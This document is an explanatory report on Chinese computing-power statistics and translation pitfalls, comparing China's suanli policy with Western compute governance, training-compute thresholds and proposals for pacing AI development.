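The September figure of 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146 per cent in a year, comes from MIIT. Zhou Yuan and Zhao Yining (2026) report it in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* without stating the precision, but Eastmoney's *2030年中国智能算力规模有望冲击10000EFLOPS* (2026) labels it FP16. Annual growth slowed from 177 per cent in June to 146 per cent in September because the 2025 base had risen quickly, to about 1,054 EFLOPS by September. China still added more capacity in that quarter (407 EFLOPS) than in the one before (303).

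Most of the growth in the FP16 series is real, and equipment counts support this. China had 10.85 million standard racks in June 2025 and 13.73 million in December, a rise of 27 per cent. AI capacity doubled in the same six months, so faster chips and a shift towards AI servers must explain much of the increase. The number of facilities with 10,000 or more AI chips rose from 42 at the end of 2025 to 52 in September 2026.

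The change of precision also distorts shares. Intelligent computing power was 32 per cent of the total at the end of 2024. Multiplying only that part by 7.75, the middle of the range above, would raise its share to 79 per cent. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) mixes the two measures when it gives 748 EFLOPS as 35 per cent of the national total, which would imply a total of about 2,140 EFLOPS, compared with 280 three months earlier.

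### Infrastructure or devices

CAICT has published two totals for the same year. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives China's 2021 capacity as 140 EFLOPS on the "infrastructure side" and 202 EFLOPS on the "computing devices side". The 2023 totals were 230 and 435 EFLOPS. The infrastructure total covers data centres and other computing facilities. For the device total, CAICT multiplies each year's server shipments by the average speed of a server, sums the results over six years, and adds supercomputers. It converts everything to FP32.

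The device method includes servers in company back rooms, and perhaps some that their owners have already scrapped. The difference isn't due to numerical precision, because CAICT gives both 2023 totals in FP32. A growth rate calculated from 230 in one report and 435 in another would be meaningless.

### Comparisons with supercomputers

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of linear equations in FP64. The American supercomputer Aurora scored 1.012 EFLOPS in 2024. CAICT calls this score Aurora's peak, but the machine's theoretical peak is nearly twice as high. Dividing China's figure of 2,592 EFLOPS by 1.012 suggests that the country owns the equivalent of more than 2,500 Auroras.

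The Chinese total can't be compared directly with Aurora's score, because the total adds up FP16 ratings and Aurora's score is a measurement in FP64. Many AI chips are very slow at FP64. The H20 reaches about 1 teraFLOPS, under a hundredth of its FP16 rating. Aurora is also one machine that can use most of its processors on a single problem, while the Chinese total covers thousands of separate systems.

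The list is also a poor guide to national AI capacity. CAICT put all of China's supercomputers at 5.1 EFLOPS in 2023, about 1 per cent of its total for computing devices. Chinese centres have largely stopped submitting their fastest machines, so the country's ranking is a poor measure even of its supercomputing capacity.

### Comparisons with the United States

CAICT estimated that in 2023 the United States had 43 per cent of the world's intelligent computing power and China 33 per cent. By its account, the United States had overtaken China in AI capacity that year. The shares for computing power of all kinds were 41 and 31 per cent. These estimates predate most of the recent construction in both countries. The National Data Administration ranked China second in the world at the end of 2025 but did not give a share.

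Readers can't update those percentages simply by substituting newer Chinese totals. CAICT's world total for 2023 was 1,397 EFLOPS in FP32, but China's latest figure is in FP16 and would come to 186 per cent of it. The US government publishes no matching series for comparison.

Even with complete data, a country's share of computing power would depend on the numerical precision used to measure it. One H100 equals about 1.5 H20s in FP32 but 6.7 in FP16. CAICT calculates countries' shares in FP32, which gives a country that relies on H20s a larger share than FP16 would.

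National totals also count all machines inside China, whoever owns them. CAICT, for example, lists Amazon among the companies with data centres in Zhongwei. Chinese companies can also rent machines abroad, which adds to what they can train but not to China's total. Location is what matters for estimating electricity demand, but ownership and access probably matter more for judging who can build the most capable models.

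English versions can make the comparison look firmer than it is. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council (CCPIT), says the country has the second-largest pool of "high-end AI computing capacity". Xinhua's Chinese report of the ranking has no word for "high-end", and it gives the 1.59 million PFLOPS figure as FP16, which the English version omits.

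### Chip equivalents, rates and totals

Converting a national figure into a familiar chip makes it easier to picture. At 989 teraFLOPS per H100, in FP16,

2.592 × 10^21 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.6 million H100s

This calculation uses the chip's "dense" rating. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS "with sparsity", which applies when a model has zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. With that rating, the answer halves to 1.3 million. MIIT doesn't say which kind of rating it uses. China probably has many more AI chips than either result, because many of them are slower than an H100.

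Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which links hundreds of the company's Ascend chips, is another useful comparison. People's Posts and Telecommunications News gives its capacity as 300 PFLOPS but doesn't state the precision. If that figure is for FP16, the national total equals the capacity of 8,640 SuperPoDs.

All these figures are rates, while some laws set thresholds at totals, such as 10^26 FLOP. Dividing the total by the rate gives a time:

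10^26 FLOP ÷ 2.592 × 10^21 FLOPS ≈ 38,600 seconds ≈ 10.7 hours

The result gives only a sense of scale, because the national stock can't run as one machine. Its chips differ, and the links between cities are far too slow for ordinary large-scale training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 117 days at its full rated speed, or nearly ten months at a more realistic 40 per cent. One SuperPoD would need more than ten years.

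The number of large clusters is better evidence of China's capacity to train leading models than the national total. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) says that pretraining a large foundation model takes an EFLOPS-class cluster with 10,000 high-end chips. About 100 PFLOPS is enough to run finished models or to train models with around ten billion parameters or fewer. A hundred centres of 100 PFLOPS each add 10 EFLOPS to the national total, but none of them could pretrain a large foundation model in a reasonable time.

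### Two slips in translation

The summary in an early version of CSET's translation of the 2021 CAICT white paper gives China's computing power as 135 "Exabytes", a unit of stored data. The body correctly gives 135 EFlops, and a revised version changes the summary to "exaflops". Both versions are dated 10 November 2021, so anyone citing the translation needs to check the summary to see which one they have.

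CSET's translation of the 2023 plan can reverse the meaning of a policy by rendering 上架率 as "availability rate", which could suggest the share of racks still free. An official glossary defines the term as racks in use divided by all racks, so "rack occupancy rate" would be better. The ministries wanted closer scrutiny of new projects in regions where this rate was below 50 per cent, because those regions already had too many empty racks. A reader who sees "availability" could think that regions with low rates were nearly full, and might expect the state to encourage building there. CSET's phrase "strengthen the demonstration" of such projects adds to the confusion. "Demonstration" almost certainly translates 论证, which here means showing that a project is justified.

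The national rack occupancy rate was 71.4 per cent in June 2026, according to Zhou and Tang, up from nearly 60 per cent at the end of 2023, though chips in occupied racks can still be idle.

### Tokens as a measure of use

Chinese officials and companies increasingly also count tokens (词元), the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Providers bill by the token, so token counts measure the work users request, while EFLOPS figures measure only capacity.

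Xinhua describes "token export services", sold to foreign users, as a new form of trade at a Beijing services fair in 2026. It also reports that by early August Chinese models had led in call volume for 15 consecutive weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. That lead is good evidence of demand for Chinese models among OpenRouter's users, but weak evidence about Chinese computing power, because many of these models are free to download. A company in Texas can run one on its own servers without sending any work to China.

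The market for tokens as a commodity is still small. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, opened a token trading zone in May 2026, but Zheng Xingyu and Mou Wenbo note that its volume and level of activity are still unproven.

The amount of computing needed per token also varies. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. A trillion tokens therefore take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP on a model that uses 100 billion parameters, and a tenth of that on one that uses 10 billion. A provider that moves its customers to a smaller model can sell more tokens with fewer chips. A data centre that trains models all year may run at full capacity without selling any tokens.

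## How suanli policy compares with compute governance

"Compute governance" is the English term for using AI hardware or its supply to oversee, steer or restrict AI development. Chinese suanli policy concerns the same hardware and uses several of the same tools, including subsidies and export rules. The two differ most clearly in AI law. The EU and California place duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of computing to train, whereas the main Chinese rules on AI mention computing power as something to build and share.

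### The English framework

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that people can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, but not chips. They list four properties that make compute a good point of control:

- **Detectable.** Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.
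- **Excludable.** A government can keep a buyer from getting chips.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and their speed.
- **Concentrated supply.** A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced chipmaking machines.

These properties help governments see who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influence which systems people build (allocation), and make developers follow the rules (enforcement).

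China's statistics, which jumped eightfold because of a change in numerical precision, complicate the claim that computing power is easy to measure and verify. But most compute governance proposals require checking one large cluster, which is easier than adding up a whole country's computing power.

Sastry and colleagues give four examples of compute governance already in use: investment in domestic capacity, subsidised access, export controls and reporting thresholds. By that standard, East Data West Computing is compute governance. English writers on AI risk often mean only export controls and reporting thresholds, so the truth of a claim such as "China has no compute governance" can depend on the definition.

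### Thresholds and chip controls

A compute threshold is a total number of training operations above which a developer has extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that these thresholds are the best available way to identify models for closer scrutiny, because the total correlates with capability and risk, developers know it early, and outsiders can check it.

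| Rule | Trigger | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Developers publish safety information and report critical incidents; those with revenue above $500 million have further duties | Took effect in January 2026 |
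| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's | Start date of January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The cluster rule in the revoked US order is the closest Western equivalent to a Chinese capacity figure, because it used a rate. 10^20 operations per second is 100 EFLOPS, or about 100,000 H100 chips, and a cluster running at that speed would reach the order's other threshold in

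10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The term "computing power" in these laws can be mistranslated because it has two meanings. California's law defines a frontier model by the "quantity of computing power" used to train it, which is a total, while Chinese ministries' targets use the term for a rate. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story from 2024, confused the two and gave the US threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". A Chinese version of the story repeats the error with 每秒 ("per second") and applies it to the EU threshold too. A machine running at 10^26 operations per second would have about 38,600 times China's entire AI computing capacity in September 2026.

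Chinese technology writers also use 算力 for total amounts of computation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) uses it for the computation that went into training a model, so "training compute" is the right translation there. It gives the amount as 1e26 FLOPs, which it explains as 浮点运算次数, "number of floating-point operations".

Chip export controls limit access to the hardware itself. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips. It revised the rules a year later. Gaming chips were exempt, though Sastry and colleagues warn that these are becoming powerful enough to matter. In January 2026 Washington relaxed its policy on Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, moving to case-by-case review. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters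 report from October, says the controls have helped American companies stay ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement in Chinese policy

Chinese officials can see much of the country's hardware, but they collect different information from Western regulators. Under the EU AI Act, developers report models, while the Chinese platforms track machines. A regulator in Brussels could therefore know about a large training run but not how many chips stand idle in Europe, while an official in Beijing could know how many chips stand idle in China but not know about a large training run there.

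A dispatch platform receives a description of each job it places, so officials could in principle use it to look for large training runs. However, a company with its own cluster can train there without submitting a job, and the companies most likely to build leading models have their own clusters.

The two vocabularies overlap most on allocation. The US and UK governments set up national AI research resources to give academics and others outside the big technology companies access to compute. In the 2023 Action Plan, MIIT and its partners likewise encouraged local governments to provide affordable computing power to small companies and research institutions, and to extend public computing power to university campuses. Chinese vouchers resemble cloud credits, which Sastry and colleagues point out are quick to administer but can strengthen the largest cloud providers. Vouchers probably carry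 the same risk.

Dispatch is allocation in a weaker sense, because the published plans contain no rule that favours safer models. An American export licence is closer to what Sastry and colleagues mean by allocation, since it helps determine who can build advanced AI.

The enforcement in suanli documents applies to buildings, through occupancy and location rules for new data centres. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to stop a training run, such as chips that work only with the approval of several parties, or physical limits on how fast chips can exchange data. The 2023 plan contains no similar measures. It calls for faster links within and between computing centres, which would make large training runs easier.

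### What 安全 protects

The 2023 plan has a whole chapter on 安全 ("safety" or "security"). An English reader who sees "computing power safety" in a document about AI may expect rules on dangerous models. The chapter has four parts, and none of them concerns what a model can do:

- **Networks.** Operators monitor traffic and logs so that they can catch attacks early.
- **Data.** They give stricter protection to "important" and "core" data, two legal categories.
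- **Supply chains.** The ministries encourage "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software, and solutions that are 自主可控 ("independently controllable"), meaning that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.
- **Smooth operation.** Operators install backup systems and duplicate network routes, and carry out regular inspections.

CSET's translators rightly chose "security" throughout. "Safety" would suggest that the ministries had linked computing power to the risks of advanced AI two years before the EU's duties for large models began. Readers can misunderstand 可控 ("controllable") in the same way. In the supply-chain passage, it refers to China's control over its technology, not to whether humans can control an AI system.

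In explaining its October 2026 draft export controls, the commerce ministry said that one aim was to keep AI technology 安全可控, Xinhua reports. The ministry's example is AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the passage then calls for AI to remain under human control. "Security" fits the part about attacks on infrastructure, while "safe and controllable" fits the part about human control. Readers therefore can't tell from the word 安全 alone whether a Chinese text is about AI safety. Translators have to choose according to the risk described, using "security" for a break-in, a power cut or a lost supplier and "safety" for a model that behaves dangerously.

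### 算力治理 and Chinese law

算力治理 is the literal translation of "compute governance" but a poor match for the English idea. In Chinese compounds of this kind, the noun before 治理 usually names the thing that needs managing or putting right. 数据治理 means managing data, and 污染治理 means cleaning up pollution. 算力治理 therefore most naturally means managing computing power itself, for example by setting standards or dealing with idle computing centres. In English, "compute governance" means using computing power to govern AI. The phrase 通过算力治理人工智能 ("governing AI through computing power") is longer but harder to misread.

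The 2023 plan doesn't use the term 算力治理, and it mentions governance only in connection with society and security. Translators who find the term elsewhere can use "governance of computing power" by default and keep "compute governance" for texts that discuss thresholds, chip controls or the English literature.

China's main AI rules treat computing power as a resource. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI call for sharing it and using it more efficiently, and encourage "secure and trustworthy" chips and computing power. They require security assessments and algorithm filings from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. An article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports building computing power and other infrastructure. It also calls for stronger monitoring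 of AI risks but sets no compute threshold.

Chinese experts have considered using computing power as a trigger for closer oversight of AI systems. In March 2024 a group of legal scholars published a model AI law that would place "critical AI" under stricter supervision. This category included foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which proposed that systems be registered once their computing and reasoning capacity passed a threshold. Neither document is binding or gives a number for its threshold. The Associated Press also reported that year that the Chinese government had looked at measuring computing power to decide which systems needed safeguards.

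The committee graded risk differently in version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, using three criteria: the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Training compute isn't one of them, though it could serve as a rough sign of intelligence. The first version also lists dangers to computing infrastructure, such as attackers using up its capacity, so computing power appears there as a target as well as a possible trigger.

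### Does China build while the West restricts?

Chinese and Western governments both build computing capacity, although the best-known Chinese documents are construction plans and the best-known American ones are export controls. Sastry and colleagues put American and European subsidies for chipmaking at about $50 billion each, and the EU also funds public supercomputers for AI.

China also restricts computing power. It limits new data centres, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. American export controls and Chinese guidance can therefore both keep the same chip out of a Chinese data centre, though for opposite reasons.

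The strongest recent example is the draft revision of China's export catalogue. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. The AI items fall under large models, agents, information processing and 算力集群 ("computing clusters"). The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The requirement applies when they sell or license the technology abroad or when its owner comes under foreign control. 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) reports that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered.

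According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on highly sensitive national data and restrict exports of design technology for some advanced AI chips. Foreign customers could still use a restricted Chinese model through an app or API, because the technology would stay in China.

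The draft covers only know-how, whereas the American controls also cover chips, so it would be misleading to say that China is restricting exports of computing power. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences for the technology they need. This fits the 2023 plan, in which the ministries encouraged companies to build computing facilities overseas, especially in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme.

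Much of the contrast between suanli policy and compute governance disappears when documents of the same kind are compared. An American programme that gives researchers computing time addresses dangerous models no more than a Chinese infrastructure plan does. Comparing the 2023 Action Plan with the EU AI Act mostly shows the difference between a building programme and a safety law. The EU Act is better compared with China's generative AI measures and Cybersecurity Law. A real difference remains there, since only the EU Act sets a number of training operations above which duties apply. The building programmes differ mainly in how centrally they are directed. The Chinese government sets a national target in EFLOPS and tries to decide where most new capacity goes, while the Western programmes that Sastry and colleagues describe mostly fund particular facilities or users.

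### Doubts about training compute as a yardstick

The legal difference would matter less if training compute were a poor guide to what a model can do. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, connected compute thresholds to an old dispute in computer science over whether bigger is always better. Sastry and colleagues called training compute only a rough proxy for capability and expected thresholds to need revision as algorithms improved. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

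In December 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less. These models fall below California's threshold, but the EU's is ten times lower and probably covers more of them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

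*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, called the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic had said only "most", so its strongest models may well have used more. Both points are fair. At a realistic speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs nearly ten months for 10^26 operations but only about three for 3 × 10^25. China has dozens of facilities with that many AI chips, though the chips are often slower.

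OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different yardstick, called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. These limits would apply even to a company that reached the same ability with less compute.

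Kaplan objects that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. A limit on perplexity would push companies to do more of that training, and they could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They think the limit would be better than nothing, but prefer other ways of slowing development.

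One alternative is to measure what companies use their compute for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job in GPU-hours, by type of work. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also lists compute allocation among the things the public should be able to see. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) acknowledge that the line between capabilities research and other work is fuzzy, and would rather count too much as capabilities than too little.

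GPU-hours are nearly the same unit as the card-hours (卡时) in which Chinese computing centres sell capacity. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Chinese planners would recognise that description. But a Chinese centre counts card-hours to bill its customers, whereas Dean and Larsen need to know whether a customer used them to train a stronger model or to answer questions with an existing one.
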